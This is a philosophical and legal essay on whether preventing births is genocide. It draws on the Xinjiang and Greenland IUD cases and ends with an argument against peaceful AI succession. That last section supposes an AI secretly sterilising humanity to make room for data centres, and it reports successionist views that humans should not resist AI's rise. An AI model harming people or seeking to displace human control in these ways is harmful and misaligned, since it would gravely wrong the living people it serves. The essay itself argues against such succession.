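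Even the first policy might qualify. A government that killed 400,000 members of a people of a million would plainly have destroyed part of it, and the words "in part" apply to preventing births as much as to killing. A government that aims to shrink a people far below its present size therefore plausibly intends to destroy it in part. The case is much weaker if the government aims only to slow the people's growth, because the people would lose nothing it already had. On this view, the tribunal was right that preventing births can destroy a group "in part", but it should have measured the loss from the group's present size rather than a projected one. Zenz's estimates for 2040 range from below the present size to above it.

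### The contraceptive campaign in Greenland

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, when Denmark made it part of the kingdom. Better housing and health care followed, and the population doubled from about 25,000 in 1953 to 50,000 in 1980. According to Lekvall, it was at one time the fastest-growing in the world. Danish aid to Greenland rose almost fivefold in ten years, and officials worried about the cost of homes and schools and about the number of young unmarried mothers. From 1966, the Ministry for Greenland and the Danish health authority promoted the IUD, which Danes call a coil or spiral.

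The average number of children per woman then fell very quickly, from 7 to 2.3. In the town of Narssaq, 85 children were born in 1967 and 25 in 1969, and a midwife expected five or six in 1970.

A joint Danish-Greenlandic inquiry reported in September 2025 that at least 4,000 women and girls had received IUDs or contraceptive injections between 1966 and 1991, often without their consent or knowledge. The inquiry found that the practice was intended to reduce births and family sizes, which Danish authorities saw as a way to improve living conditions (Jacobsen and Barsoe 2026). The investigators had reports from 354 women, almost all of whom were aged 12 to 37 at the time (Fortune 2025). Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 did not consent, though news reports often use the total as if none of them had consented.

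Consent could be missing in several ways. Some women did not know they had an IUD, because a doctor had inserted it after they gave birth or had an abortion. Some girls received one without anyone asking their parents, and from 1970 Danish law let doctors in Greenland advise girls of 15 and over about contraception without parental consent. Others knew they were getting an IUD but did not feel able to refuse. One woman whom Lekvall quotes said her parents ranked below the Danes, "who were seen as all-powerful". Danish doctors preferred the IUD to the pill because they thought Greenlandic women could not manage a daily tablet.

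The case became widely known only in 2022, through a Danish podcast. Some women had spent decades not knowing why they could not have children. "It turns out we were treated like animals," Inger Platou, now 70, told Reuters. She said she woke from what she had been told was a minor operation and discovered that she had an IUD. A doctor later told her that complications had left her unable to become pregnant, and she adopted two children from Colombia.

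CFR's *Women This Week* reports that 349 of 410 cases in the inquiry involved later health complications, including heavy bleeding, serious infections, scarred fallopian tubes and, for some women, removal of the womb. GENDER.ED's *A Framework for Understanding Reproductive Oppression in Kalaallit Nunaat (Greenland)* adds that many women describe the IUD insertion itself as a sexual assault. An IUD is meant to be reversible, but for women like Platou it had the same result as sterilisation.

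In 2025 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised for what she called "systematic discrimination". Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, apologised for cases after 1992, when Greenland took over its health service. On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament approved payments of 300,000 kroner (about $46,800) to each affected woman. Uullat Bach, one of 143 women who had sued the Danish state, called the apology "not enough". *The Greenlandic Forced Contraception Cases*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, criticises the payments because they compensate individuals for a harm that the Inuit also suffered as a community.

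### The experts' disagreement over genocide

In 2024 Greenland's government asked three lawyers and a psychologist whether the campaign had violated human rights and whether it met the definition of genocide. The group split before it finished, and on 28 August 2026 the government published two reports. Dalee Sambo Dorough, an Alaskan lawyer and former chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Council, wrote one with Miriam Cullen, a law professor in Copenhagen. The lawyer Jonas Christoffersen, a former head of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, wrote the other with the psychologist Jensine Nedergaard.

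All four agreed that doctors had wronged women by giving them contraception without valid consent. They disagreed about how widespread this was and why it happened. In the Politiken essay *De to danske eksperter bag spiralundersøgelse* (2026), Christoffersen and Nedergaard wrote that it was simply wrong to describe the practice as systematic abuse of women and girls meant to limit Greenland's population. If they are right, it is doubtful that there was even a policy of imposing measures to prevent births, and the question of special intent hardly arises. But the 2025 inquiry found that the practice was meant to reduce births.

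They concluded that there was no genocide. AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted* (2026) quotes their finding that no authority or health professional had "any intention of destroying the Greenlandic population or a significant proportion of it". Christoffersen told the Danish news agency Ritzau the same day that the Convention requires an aim to destroy the population, and that there was no evidence of one (*Forfatter af rapport ser nul beviser for folkedrab i spiralsagen*, 2026).

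Dorough and Cullen did not find that genocide had taken place either, but they did not rule it out. They thought that contraception alone could not establish genocidal intent, and that a court should also consider Denmark's other actions in Greenland, such as placing Inuit children with Danish families. A full review might then confirm the intent, which they still considered "a possible inference". According to Okkels's *Var det folkedrab?* (2026), they thought only a court with the power to summon all the evidence could settle the matter.

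The child removals are legally relevant because judges infer intent from a state's whole conduct towards a group, and because the Convention lists forcibly transferring children among the acts that can constitute genocide. But the ICJ requires that intent to destroy be the only reasonable inference, which is a much higher standard than a possible inference.

In their boldest legal point, Dorough and Cullen found it "difficult to imagine circumstances" in which an attempt to substantially reduce a single ethnic group's population could lack intent to destroy it in part. That is plausible for an attempt to make a people much smaller than it is. But they found reason to believe that "limiting population growth" had been one factor in how doctors approached contraception, and an official could want to slow growth without wanting fewer Greenlanders than there already were. Greenland's population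 was growing by 4.2% a year in 1965, fast enough to double in about 17 years. It shrank slightly in 1977, but since 1975 women in Greenland have had between two and 2.7 children on average, roughly enough to replace each generation.

Dorough and Cullen also found a reasonable basis to believe that Denmark had breached its duty to prevent genocide. In their view, Denmark learned as early as 1969 of a serious risk that the programme amounted to preventing births within a group, and did not do everything in its power to stop it. This is hard to reconcile with their failure to establish special intent. The ICJ held in 2007 that a state breaches the duty to prevent only if genocide actually takes place, so a court would have to find that intent before it could find Denmark in breach. A state can also know that a programme prevents births without knowing that anyone wants to destroy a people.

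Lekvall, writing before the two reports, makes a stronger case for genocide. She argues that an intent to destroy can coexist with a wish to save money or to help women plan their families. She also argues that choosing a reversible method does not rule out this intent, since genocide does not require the most efficient means. Both points are correct, but they only remove objections. To show the intent itself, she relies on the scale of the campaign, the drop in births and the fact that it took place in Greenland and not in mainland Denmark. A wish to save money explains all three quite well, because the population and the costs were growing so fast in Greenland. Lekvall concludes only that the campaign may have been genocide and that more investigation is needed.

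Greenland's government accepted Dorough and Cullen's report and rejected the other. According to AP, it said an expert had found the rejected report below recognised scientific standards, while B.T.'s *Grønlands regering* (2026) notes that both reports had passed peer review. The justice minister, Mariane Paviasen Jensen, said the government could not say whether there had been a genocide. The dispute was also politically awkward because US President Donald Trump wants to take control of Greenland and his administration has publicised allegations against Denmark. The researchers and the women concerned asked that nobody use the findings in that argument.

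### A commission instead of a court

On the day the reports came out, Greenland's government announced a truth and reconciliation commission, and Frederiksen supported it. Nielsen said the commission should focus on "uncovering the truth" and not on assigning blame. Some opposition politicians wanted the ICJ to decide instead.

In *Når jura ikke hjælper*, a column in a Danish weekly, Kastrup (2026) argues that such a case would probably fail for lack of proof of intent. Kastrup also points out that Greenland cannot sue because it is not a state, and that Denmark is unlikely to sue itself. This overlooks that any other state that has joined the Convention could bring the case, as The Gambia did for the Rohingya. The claimant would still have to prove intent half a century after the events, with many of the officials dead. Henriette Berthelsen, who was given an IUD without her consent when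 she was young, does not want the case to go to The Hague, because it would take a very long time and be painful. She would prefer a commission.

### Coercion without agreement on intent

There is good evidence of coercion in both Xinjiang and Greenland. Uyghur women faced detention if they refused birth control, and many Greenlandic women were never asked for their consent. Births fell steeply in both places. People dispute whether either government wanted to destroy a people or only to reduce its births.

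The surrounding conduct makes the case against China stronger. A state that detains a people on a huge scale, destroys its mosques and punishes the use of its language is plainly hostile to it. Denmark was paying for homes, schools and hospitals that helped Greenlanders live longer, which is hard to reconcile with wanting them to disappear, though the removal of children is a reason to look further. But even a hostile state may only want a people to assimilate or lose its local majority, and neither is biological destruction. A court that applied the ICJ's test strictly could accept all the Uyghur Tribunal's findings on birth control and still not find genocide.

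For both Xinjiang and Greenland, the most useful evidence would show how large officials ultimately wanted the population to be. If they only wanted to keep it from growing, that would support China's or Denmark's defenders.

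## Whom the prevention of births wrongs

Doctors in Greenland who gave women contraception without valid consent plainly wronged those women, but it is harder to say whether they wronged anyone else. Other living Greenlanders might have a complaint, and so might the children who were never born, the Greenlandic people as a whole, or humanity, which could have lost one of its peoples. Anyone explaining why preventing births is wrong has to decide which of these complaints are sound.

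People can suffer a loss without being wronged, as when an earthquake destroys their house. To wrong people is to violate a claim they have against you. An explanation of how preventing births wrongs people therefore has to identify who holds the claim and what they have a claim to.

### Five test cases

Imagine a people of 100,000 with its own language and customs, living among larger peoples. In each of these cases, its births stop, nobody dies early, and the last member dies of old age about a century later.

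1. Open force. A government sterilises every member against their will and announces that it wants the people to disappear.
2. Secret sterilant. An official with the same aim puts a painless and otherwise harmless sterilant in the water. The members notice that no more children are coming, but nobody ever discovers why.
3. Unneeded sterilant. The official gives the same sterilant to a people whose members have all freely decided to have no children, and who never change their minds.
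4. Natural infertility. A virus with no other symptoms makes everyone infertile.
5. Free choice. The members all decide to have no more children, and nobody interferes.

Life feels the same to the victims of the secret sterilant as it does to the people with the virus. If the official wrongs the first group but the virus does not wrong the second, the wrong cannot be anything the victims feel. The unneeded sterilant differs from free choice only by an interference that does not change how many children anyone has.

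### Control over one's body and family

In the case of the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen, which concerned women forced to bear children, judges at the International Criminal Court based the crime of forced pregnancy on the women's right to "personal and reproductive autonomy and the right to family". The Rome Statute defines the crime as unlawfully confining a woman forcibly made pregnant, with the intent either to affect the ethnic composition of a population or to carry out other grave violations of international law. As Opinio Juris (2022) explains, the trial judges relied on the second kind of intent, because Ongwen meant to continue subjecting the women to rape, torture and sexual slavery.

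Ongwen's lawyers objected that the trial judges had not considered what this reasoning meant for Uganda's abortion laws. The appeal judges rejected the objection in December 2022. According to Kenny's *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2024), they held that the crime of forced pregnancy exists to protect a woman's reproductive health and autonomy and her right to family planning. American University Washington College of Law's *ICC Case Prosecutor v. Ongwen*, an interview with a law professor whose brief the judges cited, quotes the judges as including "the right to be pregnant". Human Rights Watch (2021) counts the right to decide the number and spacing of one's children among the rights that forced pregnancy violates. The right therefore protects having children as well as not having them, and a commander who forces a woman to give birth takes the same decision away from her as a doctor who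 sterilises her without asking.

On this account, using a secret sterilant is wrong for the same reason as using open force. A surgeon who sterilises a patient during an appendix operation without telling her has wronged her, even if she spends her life believing she was unlucky and never feels controlled by anyone.

The wrong done by the unneeded sterilant is less obvious, because its victims lose only an option they would never have used. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room to talk to a friend, not knowing that someone has locked the door. He stays willingly but is not free to leave. People who want no children are in a similar position once the official has drugged them. The official has violated their claim to make the decision themselves and their claim that nobody interfere with their bodies, though most people would rather suffer this than lose the chance to have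 children they wanted.

The main objection is that autonomy does not explain what is special about ending a people. One government might sterilise 1,000 women picked at random from a large country, and another might sterilise the last 1,000 fertile women of a small people. Both violate the autonomy of 1,000 women, but the second seems to commit a further wrong. Autonomy also leaves out members who were never going to have more children. A 70-year-old woman whose people is dying out may grieve as much as anyone, even though she has raised her family and kept her bodily integrity.

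### A future that gives projects their point

Her grief makes more sense if people need successors for the sake of their own lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends this idea in *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures later published as *Death and the Afterlife*. He uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Cancer researchers would probably lose much of their motivation, although knowing that they themselves will die has never had that effect.

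Scheffler's second scenario matters more here because it involves no killing. He takes it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. Scheffler expects that such a world would suffer "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair". Some projects would clearly fail, such as research that needs decades to produce results. Others would lose their audience, or could no longer keep a tradition or a nation going. More speculatively, he suggests that even music, food and sex might lose some of their appeal, because people understand a good life as part of a continuing series of generations.

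He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, and world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it, but people would regard the end of births as a catastrophe.

The scenario does not support so strong a conclusion. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that it combines two losses and so cannot show which matters more. People in an infertile world face their own deaths and also the end of everyone else. Their despair would show that both losses together are worse than death alone, but not that having no successors is worse than dying. To find that out, one would have to ask people whether they would rather live for ever without successors or die and have them. An account of what is wrong with preventing births needs only the more modest claim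 that losing one's successors is a serious loss.

Another worry is that people would despair only because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler thinks that people who knew from childhood that they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Nobody has evidence either way. But members of a people prevented from having children usually expected successors, so their loss is real even if it depends on that expectation.

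In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman challenges the modest claim itself. He concedes that people might react as Scheffler predicts, but asks whether they should. Most people work mainly for the benefit of those already alive. His example is an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture just as much before it melts, so she seems mistaken if she thinks the work has lost value. People whose projects do depend on the future could take up others that are just as meaningful. Their lives need not be worse overall, though it could still be appropriate for them to lament that nobody will come after them.

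The example is convincing about ice sculptures, but less so about a man who has spent thirty years writing a dictionary so that his people's grandchildren will speak their language. Someone who deliberately made the dictionary pointless would wrong him even if he found another good use for his time, just as an arsonist who burns down a carpenter's workshop wrongs the carpenter even if the carpenter goes on to enjoy a career in teaching. Timmerman also assumes that society keeps functioning, but in practice a people without young members would have to rely on outsiders to nurse its old.

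Another difficulty is that Scheffler's scenarios concern all of humanity. If one small people dies out, there will still be cancer patients to cure and audiences for plays. But Scheffler writes that for some people, the survival of their community or nation matters almost as much as the survival of those they love. It lets them think of the future as a place where they would still be "socially at home" if they could return. The end of a single people would therefore badly hurt the members most attached to it, but hardly hurt those who are indifferent.

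*Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (Metz, 2016) bases the concern on attachment to humanity's future rather than on contributing to it. If the same holds for a single people, this attachment explains why the woman of 70 grieves even if she has no unfinished projects.

People seem to have a claim that nobody destroy the means by which successors would have come, though nobody has a claim that others must bear children to give the claimant's life meaning. The official with the secret sterilant violates the first claim, while the virus violates no claim even though it causes the same loss.

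### The shared life of a people

The philosopher Claudia Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, describes the loss as social. She uses "social vitality" to mean the relationships, within and across generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. Losing them is social death, a term she takes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Patterson described slaves as cut off from both ancestors and descendants, so that they could neither inherit a way of life nor pass one on. Card argues that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murder, and that forced sterilisation can be genocidal even if nobody is killed.

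On Card's account, the victims of genocide are still individuals, not the group. Genocide differs from other crimes in the kind of harm it does to each person as a member of a group. The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust had not cut Jews off from their heritage in the way slavery had cut off Africans, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card replied that one should ask whether the individual victims could stay connected to those traditions. Many had lost the family or village in which they had practised them, and some could no longer have children because of medical experiments in the camps.

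Preventing births destroys only part of a people's social vitality at first. Sterilised adults can still speak their language together, hold their festivals and bury their dead in the customary way, but they lose their relationships with later generations. They have nobody to teach their songs to, and eventually nobody is left to perform the funerals. Card makes the related point that when a state takes children away to re-educate them, the parents lose part of their own social life, even if the children settle happily into another people.

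Interviews with Rohingya survivors suggest that reproduction is closely tied to the rest of social life. Legal Action Worldwide's *Every Day, I Remember They Destroyed My Life* (2023) draws on 30 psychological evaluations of survivors of sexual violence and focus groups with 34 survivors and witnesses. It found the same kinds of damage to fertility and intimacy that The Gambia described to the ICJ. Families and neighbours also shunned many of the women, and the community regarded children conceived in rape as not fully Rohingya. Survivors and their children found it harder to marry, which weakened the ties between families.

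These findings fit Card's account, but they do not isolate the effect of preventing births. The survivors had also been raped, driven from their homes and, in many cases, bereaved. Legal Action Worldwide was not a neutral investigator, because it represents Rohingya survivors and did the research to determine whether the sexual violence could itself amount to genocide. Some of the harm came from the survivors' own community, although soldiers who rape women in front of their neighbours can expect such harm to follow.

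The philosopher Larry May builds on Card in *Genocide: A Normative Account* (2010). He holds that the distinctive harm of genocide is the loss of status and identity that a group's members suffer. Alexander Greenawalt, who defended the knowledge-based approach to special intent, reviewed the book and found this view too dependent on what victims experience. He points out that if a nuclear bomb destroyed a whole people in an instant, its members would have no time to suffer social death, but the attack could still be genocide. He adds that survivors would probably grieve more for their families, homes and friends than for the wider group.

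Card had already considered a similar case, in which German mobile killing units shot the inhabitants of villages without warning. She held that the killers had inflicted a sudden social death by taking away the victims' control over their most important interests, some of which extend beyond their own lifetimes. On this account, social death depends only partly on what the victims experience, which seems right, but it also becomes harder to distinguish from a loss of autonomy.

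Greenawalt's objections apply less to the prevention of births. A people that can have no more children dies out slowly, and its youngest members live with that for most of a century. Its members also have no murdered relatives whose deaths would overshadow the loss of the group. Some will grieve for the children they wanted, but those who already have children, or never wanted any, may grieve mainly for the group itself.

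### The insult of being judged unfit

A government that wants a people to disappear usually considers it inferior. Himmler's doctors were to spare a pregnancy if the mother was "of good stock", which implied that the SS considered other women's children inferior. Sterilising people for this reason treats them as a mistake that should not be repeated. Card observes that genocide targets people for who they are, not for anything they have done. She also draws on the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who defines humiliation partly as the loss of control over one's vital interests.

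The insult extends to members of the group whom the government never touches. An 80-year-old man who hears the state announce that his people must not continue learns that it regards his own existence as regrettable. The insult also explains why a sterilisation campaign against one minority seems worse than an equally harsh campaign that applies to everyone, even if each woman suffers the same operation.

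But an insult alone is not among the gravest wrongs. Writing a pamphlet arguing that a people should die out is vile, but it is not comparable to sterilising them. The contempt makes an already serious act worse. It is also harder to identify an insult when an official feels no contempt. A governor who sterilises plantation workers so that pregnancies will not interrupt their work may have no view about whether their people is fit to continue. One can answer that treating a people's survival as less important than a harvest is itself an insult.

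Those who take the insult seriously disagree about the secret sterilant, because no one ever learns what the official did or why. If an insult has to reach someone, he has insulted nobody. But it is more plausible that acting on a contemptuous judgement is enough. A club that secretly rejects every Jewish applicant, telling each that it is full, has treated them with contempt whether or not they find out. On this view the unneeded sterilant is also an insult, because the official's opinion of the people does not depend on what they had planned to do.

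### The people who are never born

The missing children may seem the most obvious victims. If the imaginary people would have had 1,500 children a year, thirty years without births would prevent 45,000 lives, most of them presumably worth living. It is natural to think that whoever deprived these 45,000 people of life wronged them.

But there are no such people. Scheffler describes future people as having "no determinate identities", and the number 45,000 does not correspond to a list of individuals. A couple who conceive in March have a different child from the one they would have had in April, because a different egg and sperm meet. Nobody could therefore identify one of the 45,000 and describe what the official took from that person.

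The British philosopher Derek Parfit called a related puzzle the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known example, a girl of 14 decides to have a child now instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. Her decision seems bad for the child, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child and this one would never have existed. As long as the child's life is worth living, it is hard to say that her decision made anyone worse off. The puzzle arises whenever a choice determines who will exist. Preventing births is an extreme case because the choice is whether a child will exist at all.

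The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that people have no duty to create anyone for that person's own sake. He reasoned that duties are owed to someone, and if a couple have no child, there is no one they have failed. He later summed up the position by saying that we should make people happy but can be neutral about making happy people. Timmerman similarly describes the infertility scenario as one in which only "merely (metaphysically) possible persons" miss out on a good life.

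Narveson's opponents object that this treats good and bad lives asymmetrically. Most people think it would be wrong, for the child's sake, to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony and die at the age of two. If the badness of a life counts against creating someone, the goodness of a life should apparently count in favour. A defender of Narveson can reply that conceiving the suffering child creates a person who has a complaint, while declining to conceive a happy child does not.

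Parfit thought that causing people to exist could benefit them, but he denied that never existing would have been bad for them. He also thought that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. On that view, a world in which a flourishing people dies out may contain less good than it could have, which is a reason for regret. But that reason also applies when a people dies out through free choice or natural infertility, and it does not give the never-born a claim that somebody has violated.

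Even if the never-born could have claims, they are probably not the victims of prevented births. If they were, members who freely stop having children would wrong them, and so would any couple who stop at two when a third child would have been happy. Yet the official who drugged couples with the unneeded sterilant would not have wronged them, because no children would have been born anyway.

Forced abortion may be an exception. The prosecutors in the trial of the Nazi race offices could point to unborn children who already existed, whereas sterilisation and contraception prevent a child from being conceived. Whether a foetus can be wronged has long been disputed, and an account of preventing births in general cannot depend on the answer.

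### The group itself

The General Assembly's resolution of 1946 referred to a right of existence that belongs to groups. Taking this literally has some merit. A people can remain bound by a treaty it signed after everyone alive at the signing has died, and it can own land for longer than any of its members live. The American political scientist Vernon Van Dyke argued in the 1970s and 1980s that ethnic communities can have moral rights that do not reduce to the rights of their members. International law already seems to recognise one such right, the right to self-determination. When a colony becomes independent, this right belongs to its people, and no individual could exercise it alone.

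If a people has an interest in surviving, the difference between the 1,000 women picked at random and the last 1,000 fertile women of a small people is easy to explain. Both governments wrong 1,000 women, but the second also wrongs the people they belong to.

May denies that there is any such additional victim. In the chapter *Nominalism and the Constituents of Groups*, he argues that a name like "Armenians" does not refer to anything that exists independently of individual Armenians. In his view, groups matter because they sustain people's relationships and identities, and harming a group means harming its members. This bears directly on the prevention of births, because May finds the destruction of a group without killing "harder to see as a great crime", although he accepts that the members lose something.

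Such strong doubt does not follow from May's premises. Even if groups have no value in themselves, a government that sterilises a whole people harms individuals by taking control of their bodies, ending many of their projects and leaving them with nobody to inherit their way of life. May compares these harms with mass killing, which makes almost any harm look less terrible.

The strongest reason to resist the idea that groups have interests of their own is that these could conflict with the interests of their members. Suppose that every member of a small people wants to move to the city, marry outsiders and raise children who speak another language, and would be happier for it. If the people has its own interest in surviving, there is some reason to stop them. If they all decided to have no children, a right meant to protect women from forced sterilisation would even give some reason to force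 the women to bear children.

Defenders of group rights can answer that the right holds only against outsiders. A person's right to life forbids murder, but nobody violates it when the person dies of old age. A people's right to exist could likewise forbid others to destroy it without obliging its members to keep it going. This avoids the terrible conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the group's interest should stop counting once its members no longer share it. The natural explanation is that what matters is the members' say over their people's future.

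The political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes rights that a group has as a separate entity from rights that its members hold together. The second kind seems to fit here. A people's members may have a joint claim to decide whether their people continues, roughly as villagers can have a joint claim to their common land. Someone who seizes that land wrongs all the villagers, including those too old to farm. Such a claim would also protect the woman of 70, and it does not require a people to exist apart from its members.

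### Humanity at large

Lemkin thought that the world also loses whatever a destroyed nation would have contributed to it. This loss is often real. When the last speaker of a language dies, everyone who might have learned it, studied it or enjoyed its poetry is slightly worse off.

Greenawalt notes that May does not discuss this reason, although it was prominent when the Convention was drafted. He thinks it helps explain why the Convention protects the kinds of group that people associate with distinct cultures. He also mentions the criticism that this reason relies on a nineteenth-century romantic idea of nations, in which each nation has one fixed character that all its members share.

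Rwanda is a greater problem for the argument because, as May points out, the Tutsi had no language or culture that set them apart from the Hutu. If the wrong of genocide lay in depriving humanity of a distinct culture, destroying the Tutsi would have been a lesser genocide, which nobody should accept. The argument also makes a people's protection depend on its usefulness to others, but a small people that has contributed little to world culture has as strong a claim not to be sterilised as any other.

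Outsiders also lose the same poetry whether an official, a virus or the people's own decision ends the births. They have no claim on a people to keep having children for their benefit. At most, they may have a complaint against an official who destroys something many of them valued, as a town may have against someone who burns down a private library that was open to the public.

### What each account finds in the five cases

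In this table, "wrong" means that somebody violates a claim, and "loss" means that someone or something is worse off or misses out without such a violation. For the unneeded sterilant, the entries cover only what the official adds to a decision the members had already made.

| Account | Open force | Secret sterilant | Unneeded sterilant | Natural infertility | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
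| Reproductive autonomy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Loss | Neither |
| A future that gives projects meaning (Scheffler) | Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Loss | Possible loss |
| Social vitality (Card) | Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Loss | Possible loss |
| Insult | Wrong | Disputed | Disputed | Neither | Neither |
| The never-born have claims | Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Loss | Wrong |
| The never-born have no claims (Narveson) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
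| The group has interests of its own | Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Loss | Disputed |
| The members' joint claim to decide | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Loss | Neither |
| Humanity's loss (Lemkin) | Wrong | Wrong | Neither | Loss | Loss |

Narveson's view concerns only people who are never born, so it gives no grounds for finding a wrong in any of the cases, but it is compatible with every account that concerns the living. Someone can be certain that nobody is wronged by not being created and still think that sterilising a people is one of the worst things a government can do.

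The secret sterilant is a wrong on most accounts in the table, but for different reasons. On the autonomy and joint-claim accounts, the official acts wrongly because he makes a decision that was not his to make. On Scheffler's and Card's accounts, he acts wrongly because he inflicts a loss, which the virus would cause just as well. The difference matters if the loss can be reduced. An official who also drugged the water to make people content to be the last generation would have a partial answer to Scheffler. On the autonomy account, he would have made things worse by controlling people's minds as well as their bodies.

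The unneeded sterilant shows how far the law can depart from these accounts. On most of them, the official who uses it does little or no wrong, since the people would have died out anyway. But he has imposed a measure to prevent births with the aim of destroying a people, and the clause on births probably does not require the measure to succeed. If the people is a protected group, he may well be guilty of genocide, because guilt depends mainly on what he did and what he was trying to achieve.

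Free choice looks harmless on nearly every account partly because the example assumes that everybody agrees. Suppose instead that 95,000 of the 100,000 members want no children and 5,000 do. The 5,000 may be too few and too scattered to keep the language and customs alive. Nobody has interfered with their bodies, and they can have as many children as they like, so their autonomy is intact, but they will still lose much of what Scheffler and Card describe. Card (2012), in *Genocide is social death*, lists "self-chosen isolation" among the many sources of social death other than genocide, but the 5,000 did not choose their isolation.

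This does not mean the majority has wronged the 5,000. A woman who does not want children has no duty to her neighbours to have them, even if their traditions will die out otherwise. The majority might owe the 5,000 something less, such as help to live near one another and run their own schools. If the majority pressed the 5,000 to stop having children too, it would be doing to them what the government does in the case of open force.

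On three of the accounts, someone who ends births among a group seriously wrongs its living members, even if they all live to old age. The wrong may be the loss of control over one's body and family, of the successors who gave one's projects their point, or of the part of a shared life that continues into the next generation. A defence that answers one of these complaints may not answer the others. Obtaining each person's consent to sterilisation would answer the complaint about autonomy, but the woman of 70 would still have no one to teach her songs to.

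## From the legal judgment to a moral case against peaceful AI succession

A government that sterilises a minority until it dies out has not acted peacefully, even if it never shoots or starves anyone. Opponents of AI succession can use this judgment against the view that replacing humanity would be acceptable as long as everyone now alive dies of old age. Their argument goes:

1. Preventing births in order to destroy a people is genocide, even without any killing.
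2. The law is right to condemn this, partly because it gravely wrongs the living members of that people.
3. That wrong does not depend on other peoples surviving.
4. Some forms of peaceful AI succession would impose the same thing on all human beings.
5. Those forms would therefore gravely wrong living human beings.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still welcome a world run by AI, or think that the end of humanity would not be bad if it came about in the right way. The conclusion also doesn't imply that anyone would be guilty of genocide, which would depend partly on whether humanity legally counts as a protected group.

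The first premise follows from the text of the Convention, although no international court has applied the clause on births in a case without mass killing.

### What a treaty can show about morality

The Convention is a bargain between governments, so it is weak evidence about right and wrong. Its drafters left out political groups and voted down a Syrian proposal on driving people from their homes, but nobody infers from this that massacring communists or expelling families is acceptable. Listing an act likewise does not prove that it is gravely wrong. The delegates also said very little about the group's living members when they adopted the clause on births, so they may have been right to condemn the act for some reason other than its effect on those members.

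The second premise therefore needs support from outside the law, and it has some. Sterilising people takes away their control over their bodies and families, and leaves them without successors to continue what they care about. These reasons would hold even if the Convention had no clause on births. They also don't depend on the word "genocide", which is why the experts on Greenland could disagree about whether it was genocide and still agree that doctors had wronged the women.

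The law still supports the moral argument, because governments with very different politics agreed in the Genocide Convention that a people can be destroyed without killing. A successionist who promises only that nobody will be killed has therefore not answered the charge of destroying a people. One who rejects the Convention's judgment would have to explain why sterilising a minority is acceptable.

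Some believe that the victim of genocide is the group itself, not its members. They would reject the second premise as it stands, but this hardly helps successionists, because the end of humanity would also end every such group.

### When nobody is singled out

Genocide targets a particular people. A government that sterilises one minority leaves other groups free to have children, and the minority has to watch others raise theirs. If births ended everywhere, nobody would suffer that comparison, and no people would rank below another.

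A demand that is wrong to impose on one group can be fair when it applies to everyone. A tax that only Jews have to pay is persecution, while the same tax on everyone may be reasonable. A successionist could say that ending births is likewise monstrous when imposed on one people but not when imposed on all.

But a general tax is acceptable because the people who pay it also use the roads and hospitals, and can vote to lower it. If someone sterilised all of humanity to make room for artificial minds, the benefits would go to the artificial minds. Some acts, such as torture, also remain wrong even when they are done to everyone. Taking away people's ability to have children is more like torture than like a tax, because each person has a claim against it regardless of what happens to others.

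Some losses would be worse if nobody anywhere had children. Members of a small people that is dying out can still teach outsiders' children, do research that will help later patients, and rely on younger neighbours to nurse them. The last generation of humans could do none of this unless machines took the place of younger people, so its loss of successors would be more complete than in any genocide.

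Only two complaints become weaker. One is the insult of being ranked below other peoples, although the insult of being ranked below machines might replace it. The other is Lemkin's point that the rest of the world loses what a nation would have contributed, which weakens because no other nations would remain. But that loss falls on outsiders, and the third premise concerns the wrong done to the group's own members.

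### What successionists say about people now alive

The fourth premise covers only "some forms" of succession, so an example is easy to find. An AI that put a sterilant in every water supply, to free up farmland for data centres, would impose on all humans what a genocidal government imposes on one people. It is more useful to ask whether successionists defend anything like this.

Hans Moravec did not call for force. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared intelligent machines to children who leave home to seek their fortunes while their ageing parents fade away. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time. He also thought people might move their minds into machines, and imagined a patient who stays awake during the operation and can try out the copy before the change becomes permanent. That patient consents, but the comparison with ageing parents leaves out whether humanity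 as a whole would have any say. Real parents fade because they age, and their ageing does not stop their other children from having families.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, considers some kind of succession inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. In his view, the successors could be AIs or humans with AI-enhanced abilities. He said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

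In the abstract of his February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development. In the host institute's version, he recommends that people embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that humans should not resist their rise.

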